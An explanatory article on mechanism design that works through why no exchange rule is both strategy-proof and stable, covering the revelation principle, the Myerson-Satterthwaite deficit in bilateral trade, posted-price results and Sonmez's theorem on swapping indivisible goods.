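# The conflict between dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and stability in exchange economies

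## What do "incentive compatible" and "stable" mean when goods are exchanged?

In an exchange economy, traders each start with some goods and can only redistribute what they already hold. Unless a model adds money, they trade goods only for goods. Economists have looked for rules of exchange that are both incentive compatible and stable. A rule is incentive compatible if honesty is each trader's best choice whatever the other traders do, and stable if it leaves no further trade that everyone involved would be glad to make. For wide classes of exchange economies, no rule has both properties.

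Leonid Hurwicz proved an early result of this kind in 1972. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, his work also founded mechanism design, the theory of rules that turn people's private information into collective outcomes. Later theorists found related conflicts in trade between one buyer and one seller, in swaps of indivisible goods, and in sharing between competitors of things they can copy, such as datasets. Incentive compatibility and stability each come in several strengths, and a theorem that holds for one version can fail for another.

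### Two traders and three goods

Suppose Ana owns a bicycle and a tent, and Ben owns a guitar. These holdings are their endowments. An allocation gives every good to exactly one trader. Each of the three goods can go to either trader, so there are eight allocations, including the endowment.

A preference is a trader's ranking of the bundles they could end up with, and it is strict if no two bundles tie. Suppose Ana most wants all three goods, followed by the bicycle and guitar, then the tent and guitar, then the bicycle and tent she already has, then everything else. Ben prefers the bicycle alone to the tent alone, and the tent alone to his guitar, and he ranks having nothing last. Two trades would make both of them better off. Ana could give the tent for the guitar, which is the trade she prefers, or the bicycle for the guitar, which is the trade Ben prefers.

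The rule's designer doesn't know these rankings but does know the domain, which is the set of preferences the traders might have. A domain can include every strict ranking of bundles, or it can leave out rankings that seem far-fetched, such as one in which an extra good makes its owner worse off. A mechanism is a rule that turns the traders' reports or responses into a final allocation, and it must produce one for every combination of preferences in the domain.

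### Honesty as a dominant strategy

If a mechanism's only input is a ranking reported by each trader, we can write f(A, B) for the allocation it selects when Ana reports ranking A and Ben reports ranking B. The mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), or strategy-proof, if Ana likes f(A, B) at least as much as f(A′, B) whenever her true ranking is A, whatever other ranking A′ she might report and whatever ranking B Ben reports. The same must hold for Ben with the roles exchanged. With more traders, B stands for the reports of everyone else.

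The requirement is strong because it must hold for every report B. Ana needn't guess Ben's preferences or believe that he is honest or even sensible.

Many natural rules fail the test. One such rule considers the allocations that Ben reports preferring to his endowment and picks the one Ana ranks highest, provided she prefers it to her own endowment. If both are honest, Ben trades the guitar for the tent. But Ben could report that he likes the tent less than the guitar. Ana's best remaining trade is then the bicycle for the guitar, so by lying Ben gets the bicycle, which he prefers to the tent.

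Real exchange seldom works by handing in a complete ranking. People haggle, bid and answer offers, and an impossibility proof that covered only written rankings would be of little interest. The revelation principle closes this gap. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits its first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973. For dominant strategies the argument is short:

1. Take any mechanism at all, with any messages, and let h(m, n) be the allocation that results when Ana sends message m and Ben sends message n. Suppose each trader has a dominant strategy: s(A) is Ana's best message when her ranking is A, whatever Ben sends, and t(B) is Ben's best message when his ranking is B.
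2. Build a new mechanism that takes in rankings and sends those messages on the traders' behalf, so that f(A, B) = h(s(A), t(B)).
3. If Ana could gain in the new mechanism by reporting A′ instead of A, she could have gained in the old one by sending s(A′) instead of s(A). That contradicts step 1, so honesty is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism, and it yields the same allocations as the old one.

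So if no mechanism that collects rankings can be both DSIC and stable, no auction, bargaining procedure or sequence of offers can reach stable allocations through dominant strategies. An impossibility proof therefore only has to consider functions from rankings to allocations. The principle does not guarantee that honesty is the *only* equilibrium of the new mechanism, but the proof doesn't need that.

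The shortcut helps only when traders' preferences are private. Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, study a planner who already knows what everyone holds and wants. The planner proposes exchanges over several rounds, and traders may accept or refuse them. Such a mechanism is a protocol, and it is DSIC if accepting every proposal is best for each trader whatever the others do. The planner would learn nothing new by asking for rankings, so Yang and Kandasamy had to reason about the protocols themselves.

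### When is no worthwhile trade left?

An allocation is individually rational if no trader is worse off than with their endowment. It is Pareto efficient if no feasible allocation makes one trader better off without making another worse off. It is stable if it is individually rational and leaves no trade that everyone involved would welcome.

The core is a related idea based on coalitions, which are groups of traders of any size, from one person to everybody. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, define the two standard versions. A coalition strongly blocks an allocation if its members could all make themselves better off by redistributing only their own endowments. It weakly blocks the allocation if such a redistribution could make at least one member better off and none worse off. The weak core contains the allocations that no coalition strongly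 blocks, and the strict core contains those that no coalition weakly blocks. Every strong block is also a weak block, so the strict core lies inside the weak core. Echenique and colleagues call an allocation pairwise stable if it is individually rational and no coalition of two weakly blocks it.

With two traders and strict preferences, the weak core, the strict core, the pairwise stable allocations, the stable allocations, and the allocations that are both individually rational and Pareto efficient are all the same set. The only coalitions are Ana, Ben, and the two together. Ana or Ben alone can block an allocation exactly when it is not individually rational. Together they own everything, so they can reach any of the eight allocations, and they can block one exactly when another is better for both. Weak and strong blocks are equivalent here because any two different allocations give each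 trader different bundles, and neither trader is ever indifferent between two bundles. For Ana and Ben, the set contains two allocations, the tent-for-guitar trade and the bicycle-for-guitar trade.

### How a third trader separates the definitions

Roth and Postlewaite (1977) distinguished these ideas in *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, using a market that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf had introduced. Each trader owns one house and needs only one.

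| Trader | Owns | Ranking of houses, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | House 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | House 2 | 1, then the other two in either order |
| 3 | House 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

A three-way trade can give everyone their first choice: trader 1 takes house 3, trader 2 takes house 1 and trader 3 takes house 2. If instead traders 1 and 2 swap and trader 3 keeps house 3, the result is still in the weak core. Trader 2 has the best house available and can't strictly gain from joining any coalition. Without trader 2, the others own only houses 1 and 3, and trader 3 can't gain by trading because trader 3 likes house 1 least. The allocation is also pairwise stable.

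But once the houses have changed hands, trader 1 holds house 2, which trader 3 wants most, and trader 3 holds house 3, which trader 1 wants most, so they will swap at once. As Roth and Postlewaite put it, such an allocation "would be stable only until it was realized". It is still in the weak core, which considers only what coalitions could do with their *original* endowments. At the outset, traders 1 and 3 needed house 2, so they needed trader 2, who had nothing further to gain and so could not be part of a strong block. The strict core rules the allocation out because a weak block can include an indifferent trader. Pareto efficiency also rules it out. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) defines weak Pareto efficiency as the absence of any allocation that makes *all* traders better off, and this allocation meets that condition because trader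 2 cannot gain.

Roth and Postlewaite therefore called an allocation stable if it is in the weak core of the market that starts from that allocation. They proved that every market of this kind has at least one stable allocation in its weak core, and that if no trader's ranking has ties, the strict core contains exactly one allocation. They also showed that the weak core can contain unstable allocations because the goods are indivisible. If the traders had also held a finely divisible good that everyone wanted more of, traders 1 and 3 could have given trader 2 a little of it to join the three-way trade from the start, and the weak core would have contained no unstable allocations.

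An allocation can also be stable but lie outside even the weak core. For example, suppose that with the same three houses, trader 1 now ranks them 2, 3, 1, trader 2 ranks them 1, 2, 3, and trader 3 ranks them 1, 3, 2. If traders 1 and 3 swap, no further trade is possible, because trader 2 would give up house 2 only for house 1, and trader 3 won't part with house 1. This allocation is outside the weak core because traders 1 and 2 could have swapped at the start and both got their first choice. It is still stable because stability considers only the trades that remain possible.

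Stability, however, is equivalent to being both individually rational and Pareto efficient for any number of traders, provided that preferences are strict and people care only about their own goods. If another allocation is a Pareto improvement, everyone whose bundle would change strictly gains, and those people together hold exactly the goods they need to make the change. Hong and Park (2017), in *Core and Top Trading Cycles in a Market with Indivisible Goods and Externalities*, note that the equivalence holds without externalities (effects of a trade on people who are not party to it) but fails with them. This is why theorists restate stability for competitors who exchange copies.

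Whether an allocation is stable also depends on how many traders can take part in a single exchange. In an example from *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026), three traders each hold their second choice. No two of them would both agree to swap, but a three-way rotation would give everyone their first choice. The original allocation would therefore count as stable under a definition that considered only swaps between pairs.

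A stable allocation always exists when the goods are indivisible and finite in number. Suppose people start from their endowments and keep making trades that all parties to them welcome. If nobody else is affected, each trade leaves someone better off and no one worse off, so the process never returns to an earlier allocation and must stop. The core, however, can be empty when people own several goods. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which three traders each own a pair of shoes and only bilateral swaps of single shoes are worthwhile. Whichever two traders swap, one of them and the third trader would both rather swap with each other, so the weak core is empty. Because stable allocations do exist, the conflict with DSIC lies in choosing among them by a rule under which nobody can gain by lying.

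### Why "nobody trades" doesn't count

A mechanism that ignores all reports and leaves everyone with their endowment is DSIC in every exchange economy, because lying changes nothing. It is also individually rational, because nobody ends up worse off than at the start. Ekici and Yenmez use this no-trade rule to show that strategy-proofness and individual rationality alone don't guarantee even a swap between two people who each want the other's good most. Adding other conditions may not rule out no trade. They cite a 2002 result by Eiichi Miyagawa on markets with one house per trader. Only two rules in these markets are strategy-proof and individually rational, treat traders alike regardless of name, and let no one change which house another trader gets without changing which house they get themselves. One selects the strict core allocation, and the other is the no-trade rule.

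Authors therefore speak of *nontrivial* mechanisms, those that do more than leave everyone with their endowment. The term is a little imprecise. A mechanism could offer Ana and Ben a single swap, tent for guitar, and carry it out only if both reports favour it. Each report then works as a yes or a no, and neither trader can gain by refusing a swap they want or approving one they don't. This mechanism is nontrivial and DSIC, but it is not stable, because it leaves a good trade undone when Ben would accept only the bicycle. Yang and Kandasamy write that no nontrivial DSIC protocol exists for their problem, but the theorem behind this remark shows only that in at least one instance, no protocol is both DSIC and stable. A protocol that proposed one mutually beneficial exchange and then ended would be both nontrivial and DSIC.

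When traders report preferences, the general claim is that, for given traders, endowments and a domain of preferences, no mechanism is both DSIC and stable at every combination of preferences in the domain. A DSIC mechanism may still reach a stable allocation for most combinations, since the theorem only requires it to fail for one. An impossibility on a small domain carries over to any larger domain that contains it, because a mechanism that worked on the larger domain would also work on the smaller. An impossibility on a large domain may not hold on a smaller one, so narrowing the domain can remove the conflict.

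*Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores* (Sonmez, 1999) shows that no mechanism for exchanging indivisible goods is strategy-proof, individually rational and Pareto efficient if traders may have any strict ranking of bundles and at least one of them owns more than one good. Ana owns two goods, so the theorem covers her and Ben. Such a mechanism does exist if every trader owns exactly one good and wants exactly one, as in the housing market.

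## Why does the conflict arise between one buyer and one seller?

The simplest market in which the conflict appears has one seller, one buyer, one indivisible good and money. The good is worth c dollars to the seller and v dollars to the buyer, and each trader knows only their own value. If the good is sold at price p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. Measuring gains this way assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whatever else happens, and that the buyer can afford any price up to v. In most of the examples below, each value can be any amount from 0 to 12.

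When v exceeds c, both traders gain from a sale at any price between the two values, so a stable mechanism must always produce a sale. When c exceeds v, no price would suit both traders, so the good must stay with the seller.

A natural rule is to ask both traders for their values and set the price halfway between them. If the buyer's value is v = 10 and the seller's is c = 4, the price is 7. But a buyer who reports 8 instead of 10 pays only 6, and a seller who reports 6 instead of 4 receives 8. Each trader gains by misreporting in this way, as long as the sale still happens. To remove this incentive, the designer has to prevent each trader's report from affecting the price that trader faces.

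### Efficient trade runs a deficit

Suppose a mechanism is DSIC and always produces a sale when v exceeds c. If the seller reports 4, every report that gets the buyer the good must lead to the same price, because otherwise a buyer facing a higher price would switch to a report with a lower one. A buyer who values the good at 4.01 must get it and, by individual rationality, can't pay more than 4.01. The same reasoning applies to any value above 4, however close, so the price is at most 4, even for a buyer with v = 10.

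With the buyer's report fixed at 10, a seller whose value is 9.99 must sell and can't receive less than 9.99. The same holds for any value below 10, so every seller who trades with this buyer receives at least 10. When v = 10 and c = 4, the buyer therefore pays at most 4 and the seller receives at least 10, so someone else has to supply at least 6. In general, the shortfall is at least v − c, the whole gain from the trade.

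The mechanism in which the buyer pays exactly c and the seller receives exactly v is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. In a VCG mechanism, each person's payment reflects their effect on everyone else. The buyer takes away something worth 4 to the seller, so the buyer pays 4. The seller supplies something worth 10 to the buyer, so the seller receives 10. Each of them ends up 6 better off, which is the entire gain from trade, so neither can profit from a lie that leads to the wrong decision about the sale. But giving both of them the entire gain requires 12, and the trade creates only 6.

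A different payment rule wouldn't help. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti point out in *When Walras meets Vickrey* (2022) that if the possible values are varied enough, no efficient, DSIC and individually rational mechanism pays any trader less than VCG does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, credit Vickrey with the original impossibility and themselves prove a version with a weaker honesty requirement. Vickrey's result, as they describe it, doesn't mention individual rationality. One can check that the conflict survives without it if the budget has to balance exactly. Suppose the designer adds fees that the traders owe whether or not there is a sale. To preserve honesty, the buyer's fee can depend only on c and the seller's only on v. The two fees must add up to the deficit in every case:

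| Buyer's value v | Seller's value c | Fees must total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

The top two rows contain the same four fees as the bottom two, but the top two add up to 8 and the bottom two to 10, so no such fees exist. A flat fee of 6 from each trader would always cover the deficit, which is never more than 12. But it would usually collect more than the deficit, and the traders would lose the excess. It would also charge 6 to a buyer who bought nothing.

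### A balanced budget leaves only posted prices

The same conflict appears if we start from a balanced budget instead. Suppose the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and the outcome need not be efficient. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are then essentially the only mechanisms that give both traders a dominant strategy. A posted price is fixed before either trader reports anything, and the good changes hands only if both agree to that price.

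For mechanisms that don't use chance, there is a short argument. If there is no sale, nobody pays anything, because individual rationality forbids taking money from either trader and a balanced budget leaves no one else to take it from. The rest takes three steps:

1. With c held fixed, every buyer who trades pays the same price, for the reason given above. With v held fixed, every seller who trades receives the same price.
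2. If a buyer with value v trades with a particular seller, so does a buyer with any higher value. Otherwise the higher-value buyer would gain nothing by being honest, and could report v and get the good for a price no higher than v.
3. Take any two pairs that trade, (v₁, c₁) and (v₂, c₂), and let v* be the higher of the two buyer values. By step 2, a buyer with value v* trades with either seller. By step 1, this buyer pays seller c₁ the same price that v₁ pays, and pays seller c₂ the same price that v₂ pays. Also by step 1, both sellers receive the same price from v*. So the two original pairs trade at the same price.

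Budget balance means that the buyer pays the same price the seller receives. That price can't depend on v if the buyer is to report honestly, or on c if the seller is to report honestly, so it must be the same for all values of v and c.

No constant price is stable for every v and c. A price of 7 works when v = 10 and c = 4. When v = 6 and c = 2, a sale would create a gain of 4, but the buyer won't pay 7. A price of 5 would work for both of these pairs, but the seller would refuse it when v = 10 and c = 8. For any price between 0 and 12, there are pairs with v above c where both values are above the price or both are below it, so either the seller or the buyer refuses to trade.

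The clash between efficiency and budget balance is easier to see in a diagram. Each point in a square represents a pair of values, with the seller's on the horizontal axis and the buyer's on the vertical. In *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues (2025) describe every DSIC and individually rational mechanism by the region of the square in which a sale takes place. If a sale takes place at one pair of values, it also takes place when the buyer's value is higher or the seller's is lower. For any point in the region, the buyer pays the buyer's value at the boundary directly below, and the seller receives the seller's value at the boundary directly to the right.

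Under efficient trade, the region is the triangle above the diagonal. From the point with c = 4 and v = 10, moving down reaches the diagonal at v = 4, and moving right reaches it at c = 10. For the budget to balance, both moves must give the same number from every point in the region. Only a rectangle with its lower right corner on the diagonal has that property, and that corner gives the posted price. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) describes the same reduction from many possible regions to fixed prices.

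### Attempts to make the price more flexible

Drawing the price at random doesn't help. *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) gives an example that at first appears to improve on a posted price. Values lie between 0 and 1, and when v exceeds c, the good is sold with probability v − c at a price halfway between the two reports. With c = 0.2 and v = 0.8, a sale happens with probability 0.6 at a price of 0.5. Honesty is a dominant strategy even though the price depends on the reports.

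But the traders would do equally well if someone drew a price at random between 0 and 1 and let them accept or refuse it. The price falls between 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.6, and averages 0.5 when it does. The other 40% of the time, a worthwhile sale doesn't happen. Čopič and Ponsatí prove that if traders don't mind risk, every mechanism of this kind gives the same payoffs as some randomly drawn posted price. Hagerty and Rogerson had proved this only under technical conditions, such as prices that vary smoothly with the reports or mechanisms that don't use chance.

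The designer could instead set only a maximum price and let the seller offer the good for less, a rule Börgers and Li (2018) discuss in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*. With a cap of 7, a seller with c = 2 could offer the good for 5 and sell to the buyer with v = 6. This allows more trade than a posted price of 7, but the seller no longer has a dominant strategy, because the best discount depends on what the seller believes about the buyer. A seller who guesses wrong may still ask more than the buyer will pay.

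With a third trader, the designer isn't limited to posted prices. Hagerty and Rogerson conjectured that posted prices might be the only possibility with any number of traders, but Yoon (2021), in *Robust double auction mechanisms*, refuted this with an example of one seller and two buyers. The price is the lower of the two buyers' reported values, and the buyer with the higher value gets the good if the seller's value is below that price. If the buyers' values are 7 and 5 and the seller's is 3, the good sells for 5. The price can depend on the buyers' reports because the buyer whose report sets it isn't the one who pays. But if the seller's value is 6, there is no sale, although the buyer with value 7 would pay more than 6.

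### How much variety in values does the conflict need?

The proof of the deficit used buyers and sellers whose values are very close to the other side's. If the possible values are restricted enough, the conflict disappears. When every possible v is above every possible c, any fixed price between the two ranges is stable. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the ranges overlap but only their endpoints occur. The seller's value is 1 or 4, and the buyer's is 0 or 3. The only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a posted price of 2 achieves it.

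However, two possible values on each side can be enough to restore the conflict. Suppose the seller's value c is 2 or 8 and the buyer's value v is 6 or 10. A sale is worthwhile except when v = 6 and c = 8. When c = 2, the buyer must be able to buy at v = 6, so the buyer pays at most 6, even if v = 10. When v = 10, the seller must be able to sell at c = 8, so the seller receives at least 8, even if c = 2. If v = 10 and c = 2, the buyer therefore pays at most 6 while the seller receives at least 8, leaving a deficit of at least 2.

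Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash (2022), in *Mechanism Learning for Trading Networks*, prove the general version of this argument. A trading network is a set of firms linked by possible contracts between pairs, and their theorem covers networks with one possible trade between two firms. No mechanism for such a network can be DSIC, efficient, individually rational and free of deficits if two conditions hold. First, some combination of the firms' values makes the trade a loss overall. Second, for every value either firm could have, the other has a possible value that makes the trade worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite's example fails the second condition, because no possible buyer value makes trade worthwhile when the seller's value is 4. Since a network with one possible trade is just bilateral trade, the theorem's contribution is that it doesn't require a continuous range of values.

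Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, distinguish strong budget balance, in which the seller receives everything the buyer pays, from weak budget balance, in which the seller may receive less and the difference is lost to both traders. They call this loss money burning. In the example with two values on each side, the deficit argument rules out efficient trade under either condition.

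Babaioff and colleagues show that burning money doesn't improve mechanisms that don't use chance, even when full efficiency isn't required. For instance, if such a mechanism produces a sale both at v = 10, c = 8 and at v = 6, c = 2, it must also produce one at v = 10, c = 2. There the buyer pays at most 6 and the seller receives at least 8, so the mechanism needs a subsidy. Mechanisms that combine chance with money burning can avoid this deficit by making each of the first two sales less than certain. Babaioff and colleagues show that these mechanisms can leave both traders much better off than any posted price would. They still aren't stable, because some worthwhile sales don't happen and the burnt money is a loss.

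### Who would pay the subsidy?

If an outsider covered the deficit, the conflict between the buyer and the seller would disappear, since under VCG both would report honestly and every worthwhile trade would happen. But the outsider would have to pay v − c for each trade and would get nothing back.

If both values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the buyer's value is higher half the time, and the average difference is then 1/3. The expected deficit is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The expected gain from efficient trade is also 1/6, because the deficit equals the gain in every case. The traders together receive 1/3 on average, half of it from the trade and half from the sponsor. Counting all three people, there is still a net gain of 1/6, so a government that wanted the good to go to whoever values it more might think the money well spent. A sponsor who cared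 only about their own money would stay out, so the mechanism isn't individually rational if we count the sponsor as a member of the economy.

The sponsor could recover the money through an entry fee if the buyer and the seller agreed to it before learning their values. At that point each expects to gain 1/6 from the VCG mechanism, so each might agree to pay 1/12, and the sponsor would break even on average. But a buyer who already knows that v = 0 expects no gain and won't pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that for uniform values, 1/6 is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible if people who know their own values are free to stay away, even when honesty has to be best only on average, given beliefs about the other trader. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result by McAfee that an uninformed third party who absorbs budget imbalances can make efficient trade possible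 when the gains expected in advance are large.

Sponsors would also have to worry about collusion, because DSIC guarantees only that no trader can gain by lying alone. Under VCG, a seller with c = 4 who reports 0 to a buyer with v = 10 still receives 10, but the buyer now pays 0 instead of 4. Similarly, a buyer who reports 12 raises the seller's receipts without changing his own payment. If both do this, the sponsor's bill rises from 6 to 12, and each trader is better off than if both had been honest. They could even profit from a sale that should not take place. With v = 4 and c = 6, the same two lies would give the buyer a free good worth 4 and the seller a profit of 6.

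### More traders and more goods

Delacrétaz and colleagues connect the deficit to market-clearing prices, also called Walrasian prices, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. With one buyer and one seller, every price from c to v clears the market, and the VCG deficit is the gap between the highest and lowest of these prices. If there are many traders, the goods are identical, and nobody owns or wants more than one unit, the deficit is the gap between the highest and lowest market-clearing prices in that larger market, multiplied by the number of units sold.

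Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers value theirs at 3, 4 and 7. In the efficient outcome, the sellers at 3 and 4 sell to the buyers at 10 and 8, for a total gain of 11. Any price from 5 to 7 clears the market. Below 5, the third buyer would also want a unit, and above 7, the third seller would also want to sell. Under VCG, each successful buyer pays 5 and each successful seller receives 7, so the deficit is 4. The deficit no longer equals the whole gain because each trader now has competitors who could partly replace them. Delacrétaz and colleagues also show that the same payments result if the planner finds all the market-clearing prices from the traders' reports and lets each trader choose one, since buyers choose the lowest and sellers choose the highest.

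The deficit doesn't depend on having separate buyers and sellers. In another of their examples, Leon owns a book worth 5 to him and values William's stamp collection at 7. William values the stamps at 2 and the book at 3, and neither gets anything extra from owning both. Swapping makes Leon better off by 2 and William by 1, for a total gain of 3. VCG also pays each trader the other's gain, so Leon receives 1 and William receives 2. The deficit is 3, again the whole gain. With two traders, the deficit always equals the whole gain, however many goods change hands, because each trader's payoff must equal the full gain from trade.

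When traders deal in several goods, the deficit can exceed the sum of the price gaps. Suppose a seller owns two goods worth 3 and 2 to her separately but only 4 together, and a buyer values them at 5 and 7, or 12 for both. Market-clearing prices run from 3 to 5 for one good and from 2 to 7 for the other, so the gaps add up to 7. But the buyer pays 4, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller receives 12, which is the buyer's value for both goods, so the deficit is 8. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that whenever market-clearing prices exist, no efficient, DSIC and individually rational mechanism can run a surplus.

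However, the deficit can be zero. For example, three people might each own one unit of a good, have use for up to two, and value each unit at 9, 6 and 3 respectively. Efficiency requires the person who values a unit at 3 to sell to the person who values it at 9. The only market-clearing price is 6, the value of the person in the middle, who neither buys nor sells. The buyer and seller trade at 6, the budget balances, and honesty is everyone's best choice. When there are no market-clearing prices, there can even be money left over. If the same three people valued only a pair of units, at 9, 6 and 3 respectively, the person with the highest value would pay 6 for a second unit, and the others would neither pay nor receive anything.

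In both of these exceptions, nobody knows beforehand who will buy and who will sell. When these roles are fixed and values vary continuously, the highest and lowest market-clearing prices are equal only by coincidence. *Two-sided allocation problems, decomposability, and the impossibility of efficient trade* (Delacretaz, Loertscher and colleagues, 2019) extends the impossibility to markets with fixed roles where people may trade several different goods with several partners. Where preferences allow it, the paper treats a trader who deals in several units as several imaginary traders with one unit each, which reduces the problem to pairing single-unit buyers with single-unit sellers.

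*Two-sided matching, private information, and the impossibility of ex post efficient trade* applies the same approach to markets in identical goods where each extra unit is worth less to its owner than the one before, and to a model of different goods whose values add up. It assumes that buyers with the lowest possible values and sellers with the highest possible values never trade. This excludes the case where every buyer's value is sure to exceed every seller's. In that case, a single buyer and seller could trade at a fixed price.

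## Why does the conflict arise when indivisible goods are swapped without money?

A buyer and a seller can often split their gain at many different prices, and each may lie to get a better one. Swaps without money have no price to lie about, and the conflict disappears when there is only one good on each side.

Suppose Ana owns only a bicycle, Ben owns only a guitar, and each can use exactly one good. A mechanism could ask both whether they want to swap, and make the swap only if both say yes. As with the single swap discussed earlier, neither can gain by answering dishonestly, so the mechanism is DSIC. It is also stable, because the swap happens whenever both would gain from it, and otherwise at least one of them would refuse it. DSIC and stability remain compatible with any number of traders who own one good each. *Equity in obviously strategy-proof exchange* (2025) notes that top trading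 cycles, in which traders pass goods around closed loops, is then the only rule that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof.

### Adding one good

Now suppose Ana also owns a tent, and both traders have the rankings from the earlier example. Of the eight possible allocations, Ana would refuse the four that leave her with fewer than two goods, and Ben would refuse the one that leaves him with none. The other three are the endowment and two trades that both traders prefer to it: the tent for the guitar, which Ana likes better, and the bicycle for the guitar, which Ben likes better. Those two trades are therefore the only stable allocations.

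When Ana and Ben are honest, a stable mechanism must select one of these trades, and either choice lets one of them gain by lying. If it selects the tent for the guitar, Ben could tell the same lie as before, that he likes the tent less than his guitar. According to the reports, only the bicycle trade would then benefit both traders, so a stable mechanism must select it, and Ben gets the bicycle. If it selects the bicycle for the guitar, Ana could report that she likes the tent and guitar together less than the bicycle and tent she already has. Only the tent trade would then appear to benefit both, so the mechanism must select it, and Ana keeps the bicycle.

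| Ana reports | Ben reports | Stable allocations, given the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Her true ranking | His true ranking | Tent for guitar, or bicycle for guitar |
| Her true ranking | That the tent is worse than the guitar | Bicycle for guitar |
| That the tent and guitar are worse than the bicycle and tent | His true ranking | Tent for guitar |
| That the tent and guitar are worse than the bicycle and tent | That the tent is worse than the guitar | No trade |

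The designer can't solve the problem by ignoring suspicious reports. Some people in Ben's position really do prefer a guitar to a tent, and a stable mechanism has to let them trade for the bicycle. The mechanism has only the report to work from, so it must treat a dishonest Ben the same way. These lies are risky because if Ana and Ben both lie to get their favourite trade, neither trade happens, as the last row of the table shows.

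The argument uses only two rankings for each trader, one true and one false, and each can come from adding up the values of single goods. Ana might value the guitar at 5, the bicycle at 4 and the tent at 3. The bicycle and guitar are then worth 9 to her, the tent and guitar 8, and her endowment 7. She lies by reporting the values of the guitar and the bicycle the other way round, which puts her endowment at 8 and the tent and guitar at 7. Ben might value the bicycle at 10, the tent at 2 and the guitar at 1, and lie by swapping the last two values. The conflict therefore doesn't require goods that are worth more together than apart, or owners who dislike extra goods.

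The conflict requires all three properties, since any two of them are compatible. The earlier rule that picks Ana's favourite among the trades Ben accepts lacks only DSIC, and the no-trade rule lacks only efficiency. Letting Ana take whatever she likes is DSIC and efficient, but Ben loses his guitar, so individual rationality fails. Coreno and Feng (2024) report in *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* that, given some mild further conditions, DSIC and efficiency together lead to sequential dictatorships, in which people take turns choosing whatever they want regardless of who owned it. Combining DSIC with individual rationality instead leads to rules that split the market into segments and can be severely inefficient.

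### The core as the only candidate

The conflict arises for Ana and Ben because their core contains two allocations that they don't both regard as equally good. Sonmez proved, in a model that also covers many problems other than swaps, that no mechanism can have all three properties when the core contains two such allocations.

In this model, each trader owns a finite set of indivisible goods. Some allocations may be infeasible, as long as the endowment is feasible. Traders rank the feasible allocations, possibly with ties. The domain of rankings must satisfy two assumptions:

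- **Assumption A.** A trader is indifferent between an allocation and the endowment if they keep exactly their own goods, and only then.
- **Assumption B.** Take any ranking in the domain, and any allocation x that the trader likes at least as much as the endowment. The domain also contains a ranking in which everything above x stays above it and everything below x stays below it, but the endowment comes directly after x or ties with it.

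We call the new ranking in Assumption B the truncation at x. A trader who reports it refuses anything worse than x except their own goods. Ben's lie truncates his ranking at the bicycle trade, and Ana's lie truncates hers at the tent trade.

The core in the theorem is the strict core, so a coalition can block an allocation if at least one member gains and no member loses. Suppose a mechanism is DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient on a domain that satisfies both assumptions. Then, whenever the core is nonempty, it is essentially single-valued (every trader is indifferent among all the allocations in it), and the mechanism selects an allocation in the core.

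The proof starts with any allocation x in the core for the traders' true rankings. It has two stages.

Suppose everyone reports their ranking truncated at x, and the mechanism selects y. Truncation doesn't change how anyone compares x with other allocations, so x is still in the core.

1. Consider the traders whose goods change under y. Everyone else keeps their endowment, so these traders exchange goods only among themselves.
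2. By individual rationality and Assumption A, each of them strictly prefers y to the endowment. A truncated ranking has nothing strictly between x and the endowment, so each of them likes y at least as much as x.
3. If one of them strictly preferred y, together they could block x. Since x is in the core, they must all be indifferent between x and y.
4. Everyone else has their endowment under y and therefore likes x at least as much. So nobody prefers y to x. Because y is Pareto efficient, nobody can prefer x to y either, and everyone is indifferent between them.

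Now let the traders switch to their true rankings one at a time, starting with Ana, while the others still report truncated ones. Ana must get something at least as good as x, because otherwise she would gain by going back to her truncated report. She can't get anything better than x, because then a trader whose true ranking was the truncated one would gain by reporting Ana's true ranking. So Ana is indifferent between the new outcome and x, and the argument of the first stage then shows that everyone else is too.

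Next, a second trader switches to an honest report, then a third. At each step, if any honest trader went back to their truncated report, there would be one fewer honest trader, a case the proof has already covered. The comparison that worked for Ana therefore works for each honest trader. Once everyone is honest, the mechanism must select an allocation that every trader considers exactly as good as x.

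But x could have been any allocation in the core, so each trader must find the mechanism's choice exactly as good as every core allocation. This is impossible if even one trader prefers one core allocation to another.

For Ana and Ben, the induction takes only one step. First let x be the bicycle trade. Ana's true ranking already has her endowment directly after the tent and guitar she would receive, so only Ben's ranking changes when both truncate. The mechanism must select the bicycle trade when Ben reports the truncation, so it must also select it when both are honest. If x is instead the tent trade, only Ana's ranking changes, and by the same reasoning the mechanism must select the tent trade when both are honest.

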